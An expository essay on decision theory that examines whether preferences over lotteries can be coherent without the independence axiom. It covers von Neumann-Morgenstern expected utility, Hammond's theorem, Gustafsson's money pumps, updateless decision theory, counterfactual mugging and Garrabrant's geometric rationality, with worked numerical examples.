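# Refusing to update and the independence axiom: can preferences over lotteries be coherent without expected utility?

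## Lotteries, the independence axiom and refusing to update

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard answer is expected utility theory, in which a rational agent gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), weights that number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944 by proving that any agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions, or axioms, behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

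Most of the dispute over the theorem concerns the independence axiom. Economists have argued about it since the 1950s, mainly because ordinary people violate it. A newer criticism connects the axiom with learning. An agent normally stops considering possible worlds that its observations rule out. Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent would keep considering them, and that the case for independence fails for such an agent. Others think anyone who acts over time must satisfy independence, and still others think an agent can keep considering those worlds and satisfy the axiom too.

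### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as "a 50% chance of a holiday, otherwise nothing". A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. An outcome is meant to capture everything about the world that the agent cares about, which is how Gustafsson defines a final outcome in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The axioms are as follows, for any lotteries A, B and C.

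- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and "A with probability p, otherwise C".
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p between 0 and 1.

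Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Most presentations build this into the definition of a lottery.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences meet the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ.

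Independence makes this formula a plain weighted sum. Suppose Ana can win a long holiday, a weekend trip or nothing, and is indifferent between the trip for certain and a 50% chance of the holiday. If she is offered a 20% chance of the trip, independence lets her replace the trip with a 50% chance of the holiday, so she values the offer the same as a 10% chance of the holiday. By the same substitution, an 80% chance of the trip is worth a 40% chance of the holiday. Any chance of the trip is worth half that chance of the holiday, which is all "linear in probability" means. The formula reproduces her choices if winning nothing has a utility of 0, the trip 0.5 and the holiday 1.

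Without independence, the rate can change. Ana might be indifferent between the certain trip and a 50% chance of the holiday, yet prefer a 10% chance of the holiday to a 20% chance of the trip. The indifference implies that the trip has a utility of 0.5, and the preference implies that its utility is below 0.5, so no single utility fits both.

Many people's choices shift in this way. In Schwarz's version of Maurice Allais's paradox, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. The first option pays £1,000 on green or blue, and the second pays £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Red pays nothing on either. Many people choose the second option. The experimenter then makes red pay £1,000 on both options, and many of the same people switch to the first, which now pays £1,000 for certain. Red pays the same on both options each time, so under independence changing its payoff should not affect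 the choice.

Another of Schwarz's cases comes from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but most of all she would like to toss a fair coin for it. If her preferences were linear in probability, the toss would be valued halfway between the two certain outcomes and could not beat both. She prefers the toss because she values fairness, so her preferences violate independence.

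A standard reply is that "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is arguably a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him", and that separating the two removes the violation. But unlimited redescription can make any pattern of choice satisfy the axiom, an objection that *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay against the axiom, presses hard. Gustafsson limits redescription by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, which shifts the argument to what rationality requires. For the rest of this section, the mother's outcomes record only who gets the treat.

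### Ranking and averaging

The word "utility" covers two kinds of function. One kind, the ordinal utility function, only ranks options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares it to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. The numbers mean only that topaz scratches talc, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

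In a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because the agent averages utilities over probabilities. The Encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry with one is worth 5, and being wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The only changes that preserve every such comparison are multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

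An agent that gives up independence may still have a valuation, a function that gives each lottery a number and ranks lotteries by it. A theorem of Gérard Debreu guarantees an ordinal valuation if the agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and small changes in probability never make its preferences jump. Without independence, however, a lottery's number need not be the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its prizes. Arguments about whether an agent "has a utility function" often confuse having a valuation with having one that averages over prizes in this way.

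### One coin flip, before and after

Nothing so far has involved time. We can introduce it by letting a fair coin decide part of the mother's problem. If the coin lands heads, Ben gets the treat. If it lands tails, the mother chooses which child gets it. The decision tree for this problem starts at a chance node with two branches. The heads branch ends immediately, and the tails branch leads to a choice node with one branch for each child.

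A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. The mother has only two, "Abbie on tails" and "Ben on tails", and each turns the whole tree into a lottery. "Ben on tails" gives Ben the treat for certain, while "Abbie on tails" gives each child an even chance. She prefers "Abbie on tails" before the toss because an even chance is her favourite lottery.

The coin lands tails. Conditioning, or Bayesian updating, gives probability zero to the worlds that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one, so heads goes from one half to zero and tails from one half to one. "Abbie on tails" is then Abbie for certain and "Ben on tails" is Ben for certain, and of the two the mother prefers Ben. If she chooses by the conditioned lotteries, she abandons the plan she thought best earlier.

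Independence would have prevented this. Before the toss she compares "Abbie with probability one half, otherwise Ben" with "Ben with probability one half, otherwise Ben". After tails she compares Abbie with Ben. With p at one half and C the heads outcome, the axiom requires her preference to be the same in both comparisons. So an axiom about lotteries that nobody has yet played also bears directly on what happens when an agent learns something.

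But the mother could also keep her plan by declining to condition on the coin's result. She would still count the heads world, in which Ben would have had the treat, and give the treat to Abbie.

### Updateless agents and updateless decision theory

An agent of that kind is updateless. Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, uses the word for any agent that does not update on its observations and then forget the other possible worlds. An updateless agent evaluates its policy from the standpoint it had before any observation, so worlds it has since ruled out still count. The definition does not specify how it evaluates policies. The agent may well believe that the coin landed tails, but it still gives weight to the heads world when it chooses.

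Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which sketches a decision algorithm for an AI. The algorithm works out what each possible output would lead to in every possible world it cares about, then picks the best output. Worlds that its choice cannot affect drop out of the comparison, so there is no need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. This first version chose an output for the input it had received. The later version, which McAllister (2011) states formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, chooses a whole policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. For every possible mapping, the algorithm adds up the utilities of the possible histories of the world, each weighted by its probability given that mapping. It finds the best mapping once and then always follows it.

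Expected utility is therefore part of the definition of UDT, but not of "updateless" in Garrabrant's sense. An agent whose ranking of lotteries violates independence could search over policies in the same way, since each policy yields a lottery and the agent can choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. On a related point, Wei Dai described expected utility maximisation as a temporary placeholder for the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, meaning uncertainty about what follows from the algorithm's own computations.

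The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the game, so you had no chance to sign a contract to pay, and you will never meet Omega again.

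An agent that conditions on tails refuses, because it would lose $100 and get nothing in return. An updateless agent pays, because it evaluates the policy of paying from before the toss, when that policy was worth $4,950 on average. Nesov's post leaves open whether paying counts as winning. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common theories, refuse when Omega asks, though they would have agreed to the deal before the toss.

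The story doesn't violate independence, even though keeping $100 beats losing it and the policy of paying beats the policy of refusing. The axiom compares lotteries that share a common part C, and these two policies have no common part, since on heads the payer gets $10,000 and the refuser gets nothing. In the mother's case, however, Ben gets the treat on heads whatever she would have done on tails, and the heads world matters to her only because she judges the two branches together. There are therefore two reasons an agent might keep caring about a world it has ruled out. Its choice may affect that world through a prediction, which is consistent with the axiom, or it may rank lotteries in a way that doesn't evaluate each branch separately, which conflicts with the axiom.

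### What "coherent" can mean

Whether an agent that violates the independence axiom is "coherent" depends on what the word means. In the weakest sense, an agent is coherent if its ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. The mother is coherent in this sense, because she ranks the toss first, then Ben, then Abbie.

The word can also describe an agent that carries out its plans. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it follows the policy it judged best at the start. The mother who conditions and the updateless mother have identical rankings, but only the updateless mother is dynamically consistent. Satisfying the four axioms does not guarantee dynamic consistency either. Before Omega's toss, someone who maximises expected dollars and conditions on every observation would want to be a person who pays, but would keep the $100 if the coin landed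 tails.

In a third sense, coherence means never choosing a plan that is worse in every state than another available plan, where a state is one way that things outside the agent's control might turn out. An agent fails this standard if it pays a fee, whether a coin lands heads or tails, for something it could have kept for free. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent into such a failure. Both policies in counterfactual mugging meet the standard, because paying is worse than refusing if the coin lands tails but better if it lands heads.

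None of these definitions includes independence. Anyone who claims that rationality requires the axiom has to derive it from one of them, or from some further principle about how an agent should treat the parts of a decision tree it can no longer reach. Can an agent violate independence and still rank all lotteries completely and transitively, carry out the policy it ranks highest, and never choose a plan that is worse in every state than an available alternative? If it can, does refusing to update give it any reason to violate independence?

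## The view that independence is required of anyone who acts over time

The best case for the independence axiom starts from how an agent should move through a decision tree. The axiom's defenders hold that an agent should be dynamically consistent and should satisfy decision-tree separability, which means that its choice at each point should depend only on what it can still reach from there. Given one further assumption about lotteries, these two principles imply independence. An agent that violates the axiom will also, in some possible situations, pay for something it could have kept for free.

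### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved the central result in 1988. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it for an agent who follows a rule that specifies one or more acceptable options at every choice node of a decision tree. Hammond imposes three conditions on this rule.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite decision tree.
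- Consistency in subtrees: the rule recommends the same options at a node whether the node sits inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both.

Hammond derives from these conditions that the agent's choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Conversely, an agent that always picks the top lottery on such a ranking meets all three conditions. To get expected utility, he adds a continuity condition on how behaviour responds to changes in probability. This condition excludes, for example, an agent that always maximises its chance of the best outcome and considers the second-best outcome only to break ties. Such an agent satisfies independence, but no utility function represents its ranking.

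The names are confusing because "consequentialism" has more than one meaning. Hammond calls decision-tree separability "consistency". Sarin and Wakker (1994) point out in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* that his "consequentialism" covers both dynamic consistency and the equivalence of differently drawn trees. They use "consequentialism" for separability, and so does Galanis, who defines it as the requirement that preferences after an observation do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen.

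A two-stage decision tree is enough to derive independence. With probability p, the agent reaches a choice between A and B, and otherwise it gets C.

1. Suppose the agent prefers A to B in a plain choice between them. By separability it takes A if it reaches the choice node, because it can no longer get C there and should choose as if C had never been in the tree.
2. By dynamic consistency, the policy it judges best at the start is the one it will carry out. So at the start it prefers the policy "take A" to the policy "take B".
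3. "Take A" leads to A with probability p, otherwise C, and "take B" leads to B with probability p, otherwise C. If the agent also accepts Reduction, which treats two-stage lotteries as one-stage ones, it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".

If the agent is indifferent between A and B, both are acceptable at the choice node, so both policies are acceptable at the start and the agent is indifferent between the two mixtures. If it prefers B, the same argument applies with A and B swapped. Because the ranking is complete, there are no other cases, so the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers A's mixture to B's.

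The mother with one treat cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability. If she conditions on the coin having landed tails, she departs from her policy and violates dynamic consistency. If she keeps to her policy, she violates separability, because she gives the treat to Abbie at a node where she would give it to Ben if she faced that choice on its own.

Hammond calls the separability condition almost a tautology. He argues that an agent at a node faces only the part of the tree that starts there, so its earlier recommendation to itself carries no force. If having made a resolution matters, then keeping or breaking it is a consequence and should be included in the description of the outcome.

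This defence conflicts with the theorem's requirement that the same outcomes appear in trees of every shape, since "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" cannot appear in a tree without a toss. *Money-Pump Arguments* also notes that an outcome that records the rest of the tree can belong only to certain trees. As with Gustafsson's limit on redescription, the argument then depends on what rationality allows an agent to care about. Hammond accepts something close to this when he grants that consequentialism has meaning only once someone has specified a domain of consequences.

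The theorem also gives less support to completeness than it appears to. Anthony DiGiovanni objected, in a comment on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026), a forum summary of Hammond's 1988 paper of the same title, that the result shows only that an observer can represent the agent's behaviour by a complete ranking. Grilo agreed. Under Hammond's rule, at least one option is always acceptable, and the theorem treats two acceptable options as tied. An agent that could not compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

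Hammond's trees also do not cover counterfactual mugging, so his theorem does not apply to someone who meets Omega, although it does apply to the mother. Each path through one of his trees ends in a fixed consequence, whereas Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

### Lotteries played in stages

Hammond builds Reduction into his definition of what a tree makes available, by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the same consequence.

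An agent that rejects reduction can keep both principles and still violate independence. Gustafsson's main example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is an agent that prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M, because it risks getting nothing either way and $3M is the better prize. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1M has more than half the utility of $3M, and the second implies that it has less than half.

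Now suppose the 1/3 chance of $3M comes in two stages, an event with probability 2/3, then a fair coin toss. Working backwards, the agent would rather have $1M than the toss once the event has occurred. It therefore ranks the two-stage gamble below a 2/3 chance of $1M, although it ranks a one-stage 1/3 chance of $3M above that 2/3 chance. Its plans match its later choices, and at each node it considers only what can still happen. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, showed that reduction, continuity and an independence axiom for compound lotteries together imply expected utility, but that neither reduction nor compound independence does so by itself. He adds that real decision-makers seem to satisfy compound independence more reliably than reduction.

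Sarin and Wakker make this way out less attractive by showing that independence follows even without reduction, and without any given probabilities, if the agent works backwards through decision trees and doesn't care about the order of consecutive chance events. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. The weather is resolved before the crowd size in one tree, and after it in another.

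Working backwards, or "folding back", means replacing each later gamble with the sure amount the vendor finds equally good. In the tree that starts with the weather, the vendor must evaluate the two warm-weather profits without reference to the cold-weather ones. The tree that starts with the crowd requires the same separation between big-crowd and small-crowd profits. If both trees describe the same problem, the vendor's preferences must separate in both ways. By a theorem of W. M. Gorman's, they then separate for every event, which is independence in a setting without given probabilities. Either tree alone would allow many rankings that violate the axiom.

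So an agent that rejects reduction, keeps both principles and violates independence has to care about the order in which chance events occur. Sarin and Wakker allow that people in experiments may react to the order, but they think this reaction has no place in decision analysis, where the order usually reflects only how the analyst drew the tree. Their case is good when nothing happens between the events, but the agent in the money pump has to make a choice after the first event and before the second.

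### The independence money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses letters for the options in its pump, and the $1M and $3M preferences fit that pattern. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $3M if a die lands on 1 to 4 and a coin then lands heads, which is a 1/3 chance of $3M. A trader makes two offers that the agent knows about in advance.

Before the die is rolled, the agent may pay the trader $1,000 to go away. If it declines and the die lands on 1 to 4, the trader offers, before the coin toss, to swap the ticket for a sure $1M. The agent has three policies, and each column below has a probability of 1/3.

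| Policy | Die lands on 5 or 6 | Die lands on 1 to 4, then heads | Die lands on 1 to 4, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start | −$1,000 | $2,999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Decline, then keep the ticket | $0 | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Decline, then swap | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent first works out what it would choose later. If offered the swap, it will hold a 1/2 chance of $3M and prefer the sure $1M, so it will swap. Declining at the start therefore gives it a 2/3 chance of $1M. Paying the $1,000 fee gives it a 1/3 chance of $3M, which it prefers if the fee is small enough. So it pays, and in every column it ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

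The agent loses because it foresees that it will swap the ticket later. An agent without this foresight would decline to pay, intending to keep the ticket, and then swap it later anyway. It would end up with a lottery it had ranked lower at the start, but not one that is worse whatever happens. In the simplest pump against cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, foresight prevents the loss because the agent sees where the trades lead and stops.

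### The premises and their weight

Gustafsson lists the premises of the argument explicitly. In plain terms they are as follows.

- Unexploitability: an agent that knows what decisions it faces does not pay for something it could have kept for free by walking away from every offer.
- Decision-tree separability.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.
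- Small payments: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, there is some cost at which it would still prefer it.
- Possibility: the situation could arise.
- Preferential invulnerability: if some preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Several of these matter little. If money comes only in whole cents, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment instead of a small payment. Preferential invulnerability answers the objection that nobody meets such traders, because on Gustafsson's view an agent's rationality should not depend on which situations it happens to face. The possibility premise is harmless for sums of money, but less so for outcomes that include the history of the tree.

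A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it often requires an agent to trust its future rationality at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson's pump avoids this because the agent makes no further choices once it pays. Suppose declining were rational. The agent would then still be rational when it reached the swap, and would accept it. Since it can foresee this at the start, it should have paid, so declining was irrational after all.

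The argument depends mainly on separability and unexploitability. The agent swaps because of separability. An agent that instead followed the policy it had judged best would keep the ticket and lose nothing. Philosophers call this resolute choice, but Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against the preferences one has at the time.

Unexploitability looks hard to deny, but the agent might object that the policy "decline, then keep the ticket" was never a real option, because it knew it would not follow through. Gustafsson replies that paying may well be sensible given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they prevent the agent from carrying out the free policy.

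*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a deeper objection, which Johanna Thoma raised in 2020 against arguments that combine backward induction with a principle similar to unexploitability but stronger. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue what it most prefers among the options still open. Judging the whole sequence of choices makes sense if an agent should do well by its preferences over the options open at the start. These standards conflict at the swap, where the agent should choose the $1M according to its preferences over the options still open, but the ticket according to its preferences over the original options. Thoma concludes that no single standard of rationality supports the whole argument.

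Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either standard, because the two never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility. If an agent with other preferences is forced to break one of them, he concludes that its preferences are irrational. His reply shows that an agent can meet both standards, but not that rationality requires both. An updateless agent recognises only its preferences over the options open at the start.

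### From the pump to the full axiom

The pump works against an agent that prefers A to B and reverses that preference when each is mixed with C, but not against one that prefers A to B and either finds the mixtures equally good or cannot compare them. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, stresses that versions of independence differ greatly in how far they support expected utility and in what it takes to defend them. A version that forbids only reversals does not yield expected utility, even when combined with completeness, transitivity and continuity.

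Completeness rules out an agent that cannot compare the mixtures. Gustafsson deals with ties by turning them into reversals. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1M to a 1/2 chance of $3M, but is indifferent between a 2/3 chance of $1M and a 1/3 chance of $3M. Suppose also that the agent would still prefer the sure sum to the 1/2 chance of $3M if the $1M were cut to $990,000.

By dominance, a lottery becomes worse if one of its prizes is made worse and the probabilities stay the same. So the agent prefers a 2/3 chance of $1M to a 2/3 chance of $990,000. By transitivity, it also prefers the 1/3 chance of $3M to the 2/3 chance of $990,000. It now has a full reversal with $990,000 in place of $1M, so the pump works.

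The axiom also rules out being indifferent between A and B while preferring the mixture containing A to the one containing B. A similar argument excludes this pattern if we add the premise that an agent prefers any lottery to a version of it in which every outcome is slightly worse.

The defence of independence therefore relies on the defences of completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson gives a separate money-pump argument for each, and completeness is harder to defend. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, or between the orange and a slightly worse apple. They could trade the apple for the orange and then the orange for the worse apple without ever acting against a preference. But they need not make those trades, so Gustafsson needs additional principles about caution. For continuity, he offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument, in which the trader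 must accept a tiny risk of giving something up.

### The Allais preferences

The choice from the urn was one version of Allais's paradox. Gustafsson's version compares four lotteries with larger sums.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them millionaires for certain, and L4 to L3, because L4 offers a far larger prize for a slightly lower chance of winning. The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, which corresponds to the red balls in the urn, and in that column both lotteries in a pair pay the same. Under independence, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must therefore prefer L3 to L4.

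The independence pump does not apply directly to the Allais preferences. It requires a preference between the parts that differ, a sure $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M, and the Allais preferences do not include one. Gustafsson therefore builds another pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

Suppose the agent holds a contract that gives it L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. It can pay $1,000 at the start to prevent any later offers. If it doesn't pay, a trader will offer to replace L3 with L4 after heads, or L2 with L1 after tails, for $2,000 either way. If the agent still prefers each replacement after subtracting the price, it will accept whichever offer it gets. Not paying at the start therefore gives it an even chance of L4 or L1, less $2,000.

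But an even chance of L4 or L1 has the same odds as the original contract: a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent can foresee that if it declines, it will end up paying $2,000 for odds it already has, so it pays the $1,000. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept the contract for free.

The new premise is that, between two lotteries with the same odds, an agent prefers the one whose prizes are all higher. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle, so they must disagree about how an agent should choose over time.

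Gustafsson uses the same pump against a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the preference should not change from one pair to the other. In this case the agent does not know all the probabilities, which is normal outside games of chance.

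### Conditioning from the same premises

For choices of that kind, economists use subjective expected utility, in which the agent's preferences reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives axioms for an agent that makes decisions conditional on what it has learned, and derives both subjective expected utility and Bayesian updating from them. Ghirardato also proves how dynamic consistency, expected utility and updating are related when no probabilities are given in advance.

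It is easy to see how conditioning follows once expected utility is in place. Let an agent maximise expected utility before it learns whether some event E, to which it gives a positive probability, has occurred. Take two options, f and g, that pay the same in every state outside E. Those states cancel out of the comparison, so the agent prefers f exactly when

Σ P(s)u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where both sums run over the states s in E. By dynamic consistency, it has the same preference after learning that E occurred. By separability, what an option would have paid outside E no longer matters, so the same comparison decides between any two options. Dividing both sums by P(E) leaves the comparison unchanged and turns them into expected utilities with conditioned probabilities. The agent chooses as if it had conditioned on E.

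Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the main justification for Bayesian updating. Galanis notes that subjective expected utility is compatible with both dynamic consistency and separability, while other kinds of preference generally are not.

These results give some support to the view that independence and conditioning are either both justified or both unjustified. An agent that gives up separability can reject both this argument for conditioning and Hammond's argument for independence. But rejecting an argument for a principle doesn't give the agent a reason to violate it, and an agent can satisfy either principle without the other. For example, the mother who conditions on tails violates independence, while the updateless algorithm that McAllister formalised maximises expected utility over whole policies and never conditions.

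## The view that agents should keep caring about worlds they did not observe

In a short forum answer in December 2022, Scott Garrabrant argued that the link between independence and conditioning counts against the axiom. If the arguments for independence work only for agents that condition, and a well-designed agent would not condition, then decision theorists have been relying on the axiom without a good reason. Around the same time, he proposed geometric rationality, a way of ranking lotteries that gives an agent a positive reason to violate independence.

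### Garrabrant's argument

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not rewrite its own decision procedure when given the chance. Garrabrant claims that reflectively stable agents are updateless. He also claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that agents stop caring about a possible world once an observation rules it out. If both claims are true, the usual arguments for utility apply only to agents that would rewrite their own decision procedures.

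Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent that conditions may be unstable. Before Omega tosses the coin, someone who knows they would refuse on tails has a reason to become someone who pays. Similarly, the mother with one treat has a reason to change before her coin toss if she knows that she would condition on tails and give the treat to Ben. The wiki entry *updateless decision theory* treats this as a practical problem for AI, because a dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself and self-modification is risky.

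An agent that conditions and maximises expected utility avoids this problem if it faces only decision trees of Hammond's kind, because it will carry out every plan it makes. Conditioning hurts such an agent only when what happens on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another, as with Omega's prediction. So the best reason for an expected utility maximiser to become updateless comes from cases that do not conflict with independence.

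Garrabrant illustrates his claim about the arguments for utility with an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Yudkowsky describes an agent that sees how a coin landed, updates on it, and now thinks it has a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing. Gustafsson's money pump has a similar step. After the die lands on 1 to 4, the agent evaluates the trader's swap as if 5 and 6 had never been possible. An agent that still cares about what would have happened on 5 or 6 need not evaluate the swap that way. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem itself does not involve observations. Conditioning on them comes in only when someone defends the independence axiom by describing how an agent should choose over time.

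"Every argument" is probably too strong, because *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2009 argument by Stuart Armstrong that doesn't depend on observations. Suppose an agent will face many unrelated gambles, none of them too variable, and cares about the sum of the results. The more gambles there are, the smaller the gap between the total and its average is likely to be, relative to the total's size. An agent that does not enjoy risk should therefore rank the gambles roughly by their expected values. But this supports expected utility only as an approximation, and only for gambles whose results add up, so it doesn't apply to the mother, who has one treat to give.

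### A strong claim and a weak one

Garrabrant claimed that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to see that all of utility theory is wrong. He called utility theory a theoretical mistake, which is a much stronger claim than the common observation that humans do not have utility functions. When readers questioned him, he defended a weaker position. He said that rational agents may have a utility function but don't have to, and that he saw no good argument that an updateless agent should satisfy independence.

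The weak claim is well supported, since an updateless agent rejects the separability that Hammond's theorem and the money pump rely on. The strong claim does not follow from it, and updateless decision theory keeps expected utility. Garrabrant accepts this, and says he can confidently assert only that anyone persuaded by the usual style of argument for independence should also be persuaded to condition on their observations, and would then be reflectively unstable.

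Vladimir Nesov went further in the same discussion, arguing that coherence relates several decisions, but an updateless agent makes only one, when it picks its policy. An agent with a fixed prior and a fixed set of policies never faces both of the choices that the independence axiom compares. We can ask whether it is coherent only by imagining that someone forbids most of its policies after its preferences are settled and asks it to choose again.

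Garrabrant agreed, and added that it seems odd to formalise updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility. But Nesov's argument would undermine the other axioms too. A single choice from a single set of options can't violate transitivity either, yet Garrabrant's own model keeps a complete and transitive ranking. Nesov still thinks a decision theory needs some notion of coherence. In his view, expected utility theory assumes updating without justification and updatelessness has no account of coherence, so neither can be used to refute the other as it stands.

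Garrabrant does not expect AI systems produced by machine learning to be updateless, at least at first. He thinks that systems that can easily inspect and modify themselves might quickly become reflectively stable, and therefore updateless, though he grants that they might not. He argues that if self-modification would push a system towards having a utility function, similar reasoning suggests that it would push the system towards updatelessness, and possibly away from a utility function.

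### Geometric rationality

None of this gives an updateless agent a reason to violate independence. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* offers one: an agent may contain several sets of preferences and want to treat them fairly.

In Garrabrant's model, an agent has several utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. Each function takes values in a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1. To evaluate a lottery L, the agent first works out its expected utility under each function separately. It then takes the weighted geometric mean of the results:

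V(L) = (expected U₁)^w₁ × (expected U₂)^w₂ × …

The agent prefers the lottery with the higher V. If the agent gives all the weight to one function, V is an ordinary expected utility. Geometric rationality therefore includes expected utility maximisation, at least when utilities are bounded, but also allows other rankings.

The violation of independence depends on combining the two kinds of average in this order. If the agent took the arithmetic mean across its utility functions instead, it would maximise the expected value of one combined function and so satisfy the axiom. If it had a single utility function with positive values and took the geometric mean over the possible outcomes, it would rank lotteries by the expected logarithm of that function, which is also expected utility maximisation. Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, is a well-known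 example.

### The couple choosing a city

In Garrabrant's main example, the agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like most of all and Alice would like about as much as Boston.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. For Alice, Atlanta is worth 9, Boston 5 and California 5. For Bob, Atlanta is worth 3, Boston 8 and California 10. If Alice and Bob have equal weight, the geometric mean of their expected utilities is the square root of the product, so we can rank lotteries by the product.

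| Lottery | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Boston | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 5.8 | 8.6 | 49.88 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 5 | 9.6 | 48 |
| 17.5% Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 5.7 | 7.125 | 40.61 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta if California is not a possibility. But if there is an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback. This reversal violates independence, because both plans have the same chance of California.

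The couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston changes because the product of their expected utilities responds to proportional gains and losses. When Atlanta and Boston are the only options, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 80% but cuts Bob's by 62.5%, which lowers the product. When California is also possible, the same switch matters only if Bob doesn't get the job there, which has a 20% chance. It raises Alice's expected utility by 16%, from 5 to 5.8, and cuts Bob's by about 10%, from 9.6 to 8.6, which raises the product. Bob's loss is proportionally small because the likely job already gives him a high expected utility. With these numbers, "otherwise Atlanta" is the better plan whenever the chance of California is above about 46% and below 100%.

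If the couple added the two utilities instead, Boston would beat Atlanta 13 to 12 on its own, and "otherwise Boston" would beat "otherwise Atlanta" 14.6 to 14.4. The sum satisfies independence, so the preference does not change.

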